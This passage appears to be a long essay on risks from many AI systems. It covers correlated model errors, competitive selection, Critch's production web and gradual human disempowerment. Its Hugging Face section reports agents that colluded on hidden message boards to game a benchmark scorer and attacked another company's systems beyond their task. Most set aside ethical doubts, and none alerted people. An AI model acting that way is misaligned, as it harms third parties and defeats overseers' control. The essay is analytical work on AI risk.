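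Systems can also make the same choice without communicating, because they are alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested this with coordination games, in which players' payoffs depend on whether their choices match. Language models' choices were much more alike than people's even when the players gained nothing by matching. When the payoffs rewarded being different, people's choices diverged but the models' stayed about as similar as before, according to the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026). This weakens the hope that competition will make AI systems diverse. The similarity isn't evidence of skilful coordination, because skilled players would have changed their choices when the payoffs changed.

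### Where the similarity comes from

The most obvious reason many AI agents could fail together is that they are copies of one model, so a flaw in that model is present in every copy. Different products may also run on the same base model. A public leaderboard listed more than 2,000 language models when one 2025 study began. But anyone can create a new entry by adjusting an existing model, so the number of independent designs is much smaller.

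*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, lists several influences that models from different developers also share. Developers train their models on large parts of the same public internet. They then refine them with human feedback, which may push the models towards similar standards for a helpful answer. Nearly all the models use some version of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models.

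Developers also use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the output of a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that students can inherit the larger model's exploitable defects without anyone noticing, so models that are built differently may still have the same weaknesses. It proposes measuring the diversity of a pool of models by how differently they fail. Shared weaknesses matter most when someone is looking for them, because accidental errors in many systems might be scattered over months, while an attacker who finds a common flaw can exploit it in every affected system on the same day.

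The risk of joint failure is greater when a few companies supply most AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that civilisation has been resilient because its many institutions failed for unrelated reasons, and that people are now handing important decisions to a handful of broadly similar models from a few companies. It cites a run of failures on Amazon's storefront in March 2026, after the company had required most of its engineers to use its own coding agent, Kiro. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, though Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. The illustration's assumption of ten equal suppliers favours Hanson's position. If one company supplied half the market, a failure at that company, with its 1 per cent yearly risk, would be enough to cause the disaster without any shared cause.

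### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It used two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). On Helm, an average pair of models agreed on 60 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

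Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

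However, models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating the expected agreement between each pair of models from the answers of all the others. This is a good way to find pairs that are unusually alike, but a bad way to estimate the chance of ten suppliers failing together. It subtracts the mistakes that models generally share, which are the ones most likely to affect every supplier at once.

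Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with the models. Twenty models rated 60 résumés for 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since every firm should turn down an applicant who is unqualified. But applying to twenty such firms still gives an applicant far fewer than twenty independent chances.

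Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed a different difficulty. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of questions right, each question has ten possible answers, and both models are always certain of their choice. If the models were independent, they would agree about 81 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, κ is about 0.47, on a scale where 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would and 1 means that they always agree.

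Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend appeared in both question sets and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. All the questions were multiple choice, so the result may not hold for long, real-world tasks.

The evidence from coding, which is closer to real work than exam questions are, is mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared the inputs on which AI-written programs fail. Programs by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs. But stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures than weaker models' failures did. Goel and colleagues found the opposite for exam questions. If the coding result holds more widely, different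 models' failures may overlap less as the models improve, though copies of the same model would still tend to fail together.

Two other studies report high correlations, though both figures need some discounting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Any two cautious forecasters would show some correlation on this measure, because both err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 in how far models' responses deviated across 62 tasks, and 0.84 after adjusting for question difficulty. But that average covers only one cluster among the ten models tested.

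Questions with no right answer are a further test, because models have no obvious reason to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted the answers into numerical representations of meaning and compared them. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When 25 models from many developers were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river and a smaller group called it a weaver.

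In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with fifteen newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of their 750 answers about time, but they dispute how typical this example is, because time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Their main objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. When Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level that Jiang and colleagues took to show convergence. The original pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect survives. Without a sample of human answers, nobody can tell how much more alike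 the models' answers are than people's. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied, which suggests that users can undo some of the sameness themselves.

Together these studies make it very hard to believe that the models are fully independent, since even the more sceptical ones find some overlap. They provide much less evidence about whether models share goals. The fact that two models both favour river metaphors, or make the same mistake in chemistry, doesn't imply that both would turn on their users.

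### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents acted together against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

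*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Agents with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a software repository they all used. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to fool the program that would score them. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

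At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should carry on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused altogether. A handful considered alerting people, but none did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that would help the others.

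About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The copies shared a message board, and they also seem to have shared a tendency to create one. OpenAI reports that agents had already used the repository to communicate in May. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh version of the repository, which erased the old messages, and within two days new agents had invented message boards again, at least twice and apparently independently. Many copies of one model do not provide many independent moral judgments. If one copy will set its scruples aside because its peers have done so, most of the others probably will too.

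The incident provides much weaker evidence about rival developers' systems. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one model, but both models came from the same company. All the agents faced the same kind of test and expected the same kind of scorer, so they shared a problem. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Another developer's agent, working for a customer with something to lose, might have ignored the board or reported it. Testing that would require putting agents from several developers, with different tasks and employers, in one environment.

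These agents were trying to pass a test, which is closer to the gaming of measures in Christiano's Part I than to the patient influence-seeking in Part II. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. They seldom tried to hide from people, and nothing suggests that they were waiting for a moment of weakness. Still, 66 of the 100 also showed a wider interest in gaining credentials or control of shared infrastructure, so even a narrow goal led many of them to seek more power than their task required.

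Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so these counts rely on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Why rivals might not fail together

Hanson can reply that he expects restraint to come from other organisations, which have their own systems and their own reasons to resist, rather than from a company's own copies. Hugging Face did resist the attack in July 2026. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained the attack five days before OpenAI revealed whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack using GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that it could run on its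 own machines. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it did so because AI providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

Hanson's critics can also cite this episode, because several providers' safeguards had the same blind spot just when a victim needed help, although a model from elsewhere then filled the gap. The defence also had some luck. Wijk and colleagues report that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, probably because of an outside process. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

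AI systems can keep one another in check only if they notice each other's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67 per cent of a larger Meta model's, although the Meta model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 per cent to 41. An organisation that wants an independent check should therefore choose a model that makes different mistakes from the one being checked, and knowing that different companies made them isn't enough to establish this.

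Separate ownership protects better against AI systems acting together than against their making the same errors. If one supplier's systems tried to seize a bank's assets, the bank's own systems would have strong reason to stop them, even if both had learned from the same data. Two influence-seeking systems with different owners would also have reason to distrust each other. This makes a deliberate alliance harder, but it doesn't prevent a bank run, in which each system acts for itself.

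Systems can also fail at the same time without pushing the world in the same direction. If ten suppliers' systems all stopped working tomorrow, the damage might be enormous, but nobody would have taken control, and engineers could start repairs. If the systems malfunctioned in different ways, some errors might even cancel out. Permanent loss of control would require many systems to fail in ways that leave them holding power and able to resist repair. The studies of exam answers and metaphors don't estimate how likely that is.

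Research on ordinary markets gives further reasons not to assume the worst. Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop and can lose it to one disease. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people accept the analogy too quickly. They doubt, for instance, that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the harm in one model of a hiring market where employers receive advice, and concludes that the harm doesn't seem grave.

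The most useful result for Hanson's side comes from *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, which simulates a freight market where language models choose the carriers. Prices, capacity and ratings then respond to those choices. On the first day, the models agree as strongly as theories of monoculture predict, but how long they keep agreeing depends on the market's institutions rather than on which models take part. If many similar systems favour one carrier, its trucks fill up, its price rises and some of the business moves elsewhere. This kind of correction requires the error to show up in prices or ratings while there is still time to respond, but the systems in Christiano's Part II earn good ratings until they turn against people.

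## How competition could favour AI systems that do not serve people

Markets correct errors that show up in prices, but they also reward practices that nobody would want everyone to adopt. *Competitive selection* is the spread of whichever firms, systems or practices grow fastest, whether or not anyone wants the result. If fishing boats with finer nets earn more by catching more fish, fine nets will spread through the fleet, even if every captain can see that the fish are running out. Some of Hanson's critics fear that AI systems with little regard for people will spread in the same way. This could happen even if everyone could see it happening, whereas the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's story have to hide their aims.

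### An economy with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagined where such selection might end. He was arguing against the view that evolution will keep improving things because it has so far produced ever more complex and conscious creatures. People would see a long record of success behind them even if success were rare. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, everyone able to consider the question would live on one of the others.

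His first scenario starts with uploads, people whose minds run as software. Uploads compete for work and find that they can save effort by buying skills from specialists. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic, then hire a language module to express its thoughts, and finally pay an executive module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually displace them. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, which adds to the pressure. Eventually, the economy may consist of modules in arrangements that resemble no human mind and are not conscious.

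Bostrom calls the result an uninhabited society. It could be far richer and more capable than today's, but nobody would be there to benefit. He fears that the machines that win the competition will have no experiences at all. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind matters just as much on silicon as on neurons.

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, intense work, because time spent on music, jokes or friendship would put them at a disadvantage. Evolution produced these pleasures, often because they signal health or intelligence, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that such signals will stay useful, because software can reproduce without attracting a mate, and an auditor might inspect a mind directly instead of relying on them.

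People have escaped this sort of pressure so far partly because they don't try to have as many descendants as possible. For example, few men donate as much sperm as sperm banks would take. Human reproduction is also slow, whereas Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double within days. Any strain of uploads that wanted to multiply would soon make up most of the population.

Bostrom returned to both scenarios in a chapter on multipolar outcomes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compared a technologically advanced economy without conscious beings to "a Disneyland without children".

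He has not claimed that either scenario will happen. In 2004 he wrote that nobody has strong reasons to think that unguided evolution leads somewhere bad, or that it doesn't. If it does, he saw only one lasting remedy, a "singleton", or world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton could stop anyone from gaining an advantage by giving up what people value. This remedy is awkward for both sides of the debate about local takeoff, because Yudkowsky's side feared that one AI would hold that much power, and in Hanson's multipolar world nobody holds it.

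### Critch's production web

Bostrom's scenarios rely on uploads, but a similar story is possible with ordinary firms and business software. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who studies risks to human survival, tells several versions of it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first, several technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff for them and settle quarrels. Firms that adopt it make deals faster and the rest fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

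In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. New factories join them, with robots that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web", which can run without input from any company outside it. One member then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

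Each decision up to this point is easy to defend. Firms earn more, customers pay less, and even the workers who lose their jobs do well. But people are losing their means of checking what the firms do. The firms' real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks whose parameters developers tuned early on for good business results. Banks run by people can't keep up with the transactions, so the firms switch to digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. Competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, which nobody can do convincingly when prices are very low. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

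By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the web is well defended and people depend on it for their basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone outside the web. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

Critch then changes who does what in the story, but all the versions end with human extinction. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers automate theirs. In another, some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the fastest-growing firms, and stricter countries must either relax their rules or decline. A much faster version begins with automated bargaining programs that trade in a new currency. Within 150 days they do business with almost every major company, and by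 the second year they are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone may lead, and a person who wanders off will catch up with the rest. In the production web, competition keeps the economy moving in the same direction by rewarding faster production wherever it appears. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because a rival could take its place. Critch wants AI systems to have a strong aversion to pushing people aside, but he also wants competitive pressure reduced to a tolerable level.

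The early steps in Critch's scenario are easier to believe than the last one. One reader objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change. But big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a practice they dislike. Critch also has to explain why firms owned by people would let their owners die.

### Why selection might favour selfish systems

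Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gave the argument a more general form in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He relies on a standard account in biology, on which natural selection needs three conditions, none of which mentions genes:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Retention: later members resemble earlier ones.
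- Differential fitness: some variants leave more successors than others because of how they differ.

AI systems vary because many developers build them in different ways for different uses. Their traits persist because developers start from existing models and methods, and imitate whatever works for their rivals. Some systems spread more than others because people copy and extend the successful ones and abandon the rest.

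These conditions imply only that some traits will spread. Hendrycks also expects those traits to be bad for people. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions, much as biologists call a gene selfish. Suppose two trading systems are equally skilled, but one breaks rules when nobody is likely to notice. The rule-breaking system will earn more, so more firms will adopt it, even if none of them asked for a system that breaks rules. A firm that insists on the system that follows the rules will lose business, and Hendrycks thinks rivalry between companies and between armed forces will put those who show such restraint at a disadvantage.

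Evolution has also produced much cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to us. Animals also return favours, but people may eventually have little to offer that an AI system could not get more cheaply elsewhere.

His argument depends most heavily on the third condition. Fitness depends on the environment, which for today's AI systems consists largely of people deciding what to use. If customers abandon any system they catch cheating, honesty helps a system spread. Whether selfish traits win therefore depends on who selects the systems and how much of the systems' behaviour they can see.

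### How fast selection could work

Even a trait that eventually dominates might take centuries to spread. In an illustrative example, firms without human oversight start with 1 per cent of the economy, and firms that keep people in charge have the other 99 per cent. If the unsupervised firms' growth rate is higher by *g* a year, compounded continuously, the ratio of their output to the other firms' output grows by a factor of e^(*gt*) over *t* years. The unsupervised firms reach half the economy when this factor equals 99, so *t* = ln 99 / *g*, or about 4.6 / *g*.

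| Growth advantage per year | Years to reach half the economy | Years to reach 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 919 |
| 7 percentage points | 66 | 131 |
| 50 percentage points | 9 | 18 |

The supervised firms can lose share while still growing. If they grow at 3 per cent a year and the others at 10, they will be about seven times their original size when the others reach half of the total. Bostrom distinguishes this outcome, where a group keeps growing but its share dwindles, from the usual evolutionary one, where it loses its resources and dies out. The table shows only the first, which is relative disempowerment, but Bostrom questioned whether the slower group could hold off the faster one forever.

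The example assumes that the advantage never changes and that no firm switches groups. If supervised firms copied their rivals, the change would be quicker. Governments could also prevent it. A tax that cut unsupervised firms' growth by 7 points would cancel the advantage in the second row. Unsupervised firms could even be at a disadvantage in trades where customers pay extra to deal with a person they can hold responsible.

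### Whether people would still do the choosing

Two philosophers, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they think it resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. People with foresight decide which systems to keep, and they can select for obedience and a lack of aggression. Even intense competition need not favour selfish systems if buyers want docile ones. But Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear of AI systems that "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

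Breeders can shape animals to suit people. A dog that attacks its owner seldom gets to breed, even if it would do well in the wild. People can select AI systems in a similar way, since customers can leave, owners can replace a system and regulators can ban it. But breeders also get traits they did not intend. People who bred pugs for their flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. And if buyers can only judge whether an AI system looks obedient, they will select for looking obedient, which is the problem in Part I of Christiano's story.

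The companies doing the breeding also compete with one another, so one that prefers a cautious system might still have to use a faster one to keep up with its rivals. In the production web, the firms sell largely to other automated firms. When an automated purchasing department chooses between two automated suppliers, human preferences affect the choice only if the department's instructions still reflect them. If machines gradually took over these choices, AI systems could go feral without any of them escaping from its owner.

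Two recent episodes show pressures that could push people out of the process. Amazon was clearly in a hurry to automate when it made most of its engineers use its coding agent, but it did not thereby forbid them to check the agent's work. After the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues let one of the suspected models analyse the records. The volume of machine output was enough to make them do this, without pressure from a rival.

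Neither episode shows that competition is leading firms to cut human checks. To show that, researchers would have to follow similar firms over several years and find that the firms that cut checks grew faster and that their rivals then cut checks too. Which checks firms cut first would also matter, because a firm that stops reading routine invoices gives up much less control than one whose board stops discussing strategy.

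### Whether honest advisers would be enough

In the comments under Critch's essay, Christiano objected to the production web by asking where the owners lose. He argued that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, join the network of trade and produce as cheaply as possible, then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, he wrote, but not why the results stop reaching people. An AI chief executive that served its board would explain what was coming and ask for help in preventing it. If food and oxygen became scarce, it would work at least as hard to secure them as it would for electricity. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, concluded that the systems in the story are misaligned in the usual sense, because they don't pursue their own users' goals.

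Another participant thought this gave firms too much credit, because firms aim to raise their share price, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. For example, a company can raise its share price while poisoning the town where its shareholders live.

Critch replied that boards would themselves ask for less oversight. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the members correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act alone more often. The AI may warn the members that its decisions will then suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can stop first without falling behind, and competition law may discourage them from agreeing to stop together. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and in his story each board knowingly accepts a little less of it. He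 warned against treating a number very close to 1 as 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero.

If a system made a million independent decisions, each with one chance in 10,000 of going wrong, at least one would almost certainly go wrong, and the expected number is 100. A large company could survive 100 scattered mistakes if it could correct them. Critch's argument holds only if the mistakes accumulate in one direction. Competition might make this happen, because boards would keep tolerating the ones that saved time.

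In an example with invented numbers, two firms earn 10 each if both keep human review. If only one drops it, that firm earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both drop it, they earn 6 each. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 2 more by dropping review. An honest adviser could explain to both boards that they will each end up with 6 instead of 10, and still have to recommend dropping review unless it could arrange an agreement that both firms would honour. Several participants asked why capable advisers wouldn't arrange one. Kosoy thought people could hand the design of cooperative AI to systems that already served their users well.

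Carl Shulman, who also studies the long-term risks of AI, applied the point to governments. He argued that if advisers don't lie about an approaching extinction, the leaders of the major powers will learn that it will kill them too. These governments have legal authority and physical power over the companies concerned, and have regulated firms and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons. There are also few enough of them to bargain with one another. He compared their position to avoiding nuclear war, where fear for oneself is motive enough, rather than to agreeing on climate policy. He acknowledged that the balance could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

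Critch was less confident that governments would notice in time. He imagined two societies, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares mainly about efficiency emerges within A and makes it slightly more productive. No single step is large enough to prompt negotiations. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer restrain the group, and B protects itself by encouraging a similar group of its own. The AI systems in this story do what their users want, but the users with the most influence no longer care whether humanity survives. In 2021, Critch put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most.

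Christiano didn't see why the efficient group would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence later. Suppose investors save 99 per cent of their income on average, and one saves only 95 per cent. He estimated that this investor's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by a little under a third. On the same assumption, if the 99-per-cent savers started with 1 per cent of the economy and the 95-per-cent savers had the rest, the economy would have to double more than 150 times before the two groups were equal. No physical economy could grow that much. People could therefore spend a modest share of their income on themselves for a very long time without being outcompeted.

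That calculation covers what is lost through consumption, whereas Critch's boards are worried about losing speed. If human review halved a firm's growth rate, unsupervised firms that started with 1 per cent of the economy would draw level after doubling in size only about 13 times. How much review would slow firms depends partly on how trustworthy the systems are. In one of Christiano's central examples of misalignment, an AI drifts away from what its owner wants whenever nobody is checking. If developers could prevent that, boards could check rarely and lose little speed. But Critch expected developers to settle for systems just reliable enough to give each user an advantage.

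Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether the parts of the economy devoted to production would cooperate with each other. Critch thought they might cooperate unusually well because they share a simple aim, and so overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano gave the example of American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money and fall behind its competitors. Selection for profit therefore works against the alliance Critch had in mind, unless both sides gain from a particular deal.

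Christiano is more convincing about the story's ending. It's hard to see how a system that served its owners, even imperfectly, could fail to warn them that they were running out of drinking water. Critch is more convincing about the middle, because well-informed boards can knowingly give up control one step at a time. Whether the boards could regain control depends on how well their systems still serve them by then, so Christiano and Critch disagree partly about how well individual AI systems will be aligned.

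### Whether rule by AI successors would be a catastrophe

Hanson doesn't think it would necessarily be a disaster if AI systems eventually inherited the world. Hanania reports that Hanson puts the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world at less than 1 per cent, but expects artificial life to conquer the Earth in the long run and to be unlike us. Hanson sees this as one more generation giving way to the next, so he thinks people who fear AI successors much more than human ones are "othering" the AIs, or treating them as a hostile group because they are different.

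The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this charge in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). As he reconstructs it, people worry more about AIs than about future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group.

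Carlsmith points out that being afraid of someone different isn't always prejudice. It is reasonable to keep someone who likes murdering people away from power. The people most worried about AI also don't generally look down on minds made of silicon. Yudkowsky and others who share his views would usually care about the welfare of an AI that could be happy.

Hanson relies on the usual legal and social checks against violence and theft, and also expects developers to shape AIs to fit into human roles. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs in those roles will have roughly human values. A system might do an accountant's job well without caring about anything an accountant cares about. Carlsmith also doubts that laws against killing or disempowering people would hold if AIs had most of the physical power.

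Human values have changed enormously over history, and Hanson thinks this happened mainly through competition, accident and economic change rather than careful reflection. He argues that even without AI, our distant descendants might have values we would find horrifying. If we are willing to leave the future to them, it seems arbitrary to refuse it to AIs.

Carlsmith answers that if Hanson is right about this, people who care about the future should worry about human descendants too. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make our values more like theirs. But almost anyone would be glad that nobody replaced their values, even beings who wanted to maximise suffering. Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would have been glad, on reflection, to leave our values alone. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition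 would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort and doesn't claim to have resolved it. Trying to control the values of future people seems wrong to him even when the alternative is a future he would regard as worthless, and he thinks researchers who try to control the values of AIs should feel the same discomfort.

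A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it left out part of the criticism of people who worry about AI, which is that they assume AIs will side with one another. The reader argued that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because being clever gives them no common cause. Another reader replied that this is reassuring only if many of the AIs are reliably aligned. Whether AIs would side with one another matters less for competitive selection, which doesn't require an alliance. The firms in the production web can remain rivals while their combined growth leaves less and less for people.

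Bostrom's fear is harder to dismiss as prejudice, since he would accept conscious machines as successors. Past generations displaced their parents but could at least enjoy what they inherited. Hanson told Hanania that he thinks even an ordinary computer has subjective experiences, so he may be less worried about an economy with no conscious beings. If Hanson is right, Bostrom's first scenario can't happen, but his second, in which conscious workers never do anything they enjoy, still could.

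The comparison with generations also assumes a peaceful handover. Children usually inherit the world as their parents grow old, and many support their parents in the meantime. In Critch's ending, the successors take the water and air from people who are still alive. Someone as tolerant of strange descendants as Hanson could still call that a catastrophe.

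## How people could lose influence without any AI seizing power

Competition between firms is one part of a wider argument about how people could lose control even if AI systems mostly obey them. Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published a shorter version that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, people lose influence because machines become a cheaper or better way to do almost everything that once required a person. They don't assume that any AI plots against people, or that AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

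The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways. They influence them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
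4. These systems already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on implicit influence, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will shoot, and a company that wants to hide its losses needs accountants who will keep quiet. If enough of them refuse, the plan fails, whatever the law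 says and whoever won the last election. Similarly, a government that let its workers starve would soon have no tax revenue and no army.

This is also a reply to Garfinkel's point that life has kept improving while societies pursued their proxies harder. Throughout that period, every new machine left plenty of work that only people could do. If that is why institutions treated people well, we can infer little from past improvement about a time when no such work is left.

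### What changes in the economy, culture and the state

Most people get their income from wages, and firms make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, wages disappear. Income from property might replace them for people who own enough of it. But workers also lose their power to strike, leak documents or refuse a task they find wrong. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of the damage to come early, because people have less reason to invest in their skills once they expect machines to overtake them.

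Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have usually died out. A sect whose members stop working and having children will shrink, however attractive its teachings. But if machines keep the economy running, an idea can spread widely even while it harms everyone who believes it. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read, watch and listen to, and some people turn to them for companionship.

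The state depends on people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy arose largely for this reason. In his account, countries that gave ordinary people schooling and a say in politics ended up with stronger armies and richer economies, and outcompeted the rest. That is a bold reading of history, and moral argument and organised struggle surely played a part too. But his conclusion requires only that people's usefulness to the state was one of their protections. A government that taxes AI companies, uses AI officials and defends itself with machines has one less reason to care what its citizens think.

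This could happen without any politician betraying anyone. Duvenaud expects that politicians will do their jobs better with AI advisers and that voters will feel better represented, at least at first. Candidates will also promise to protect jobs or keep people in charge of decisions. He thinks pressure from competing countries will prevent any party in office from keeping those promises, and that voters will replace one disappointing government with another.

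### How one loss could lead to another

People could use one system to repair another. For example, voters who lost their wages could elect a government that taxed AI companies and shared out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from replacing people will also have the money to influence politicians and public opinion, and that looser rules will then make those companies richer still.

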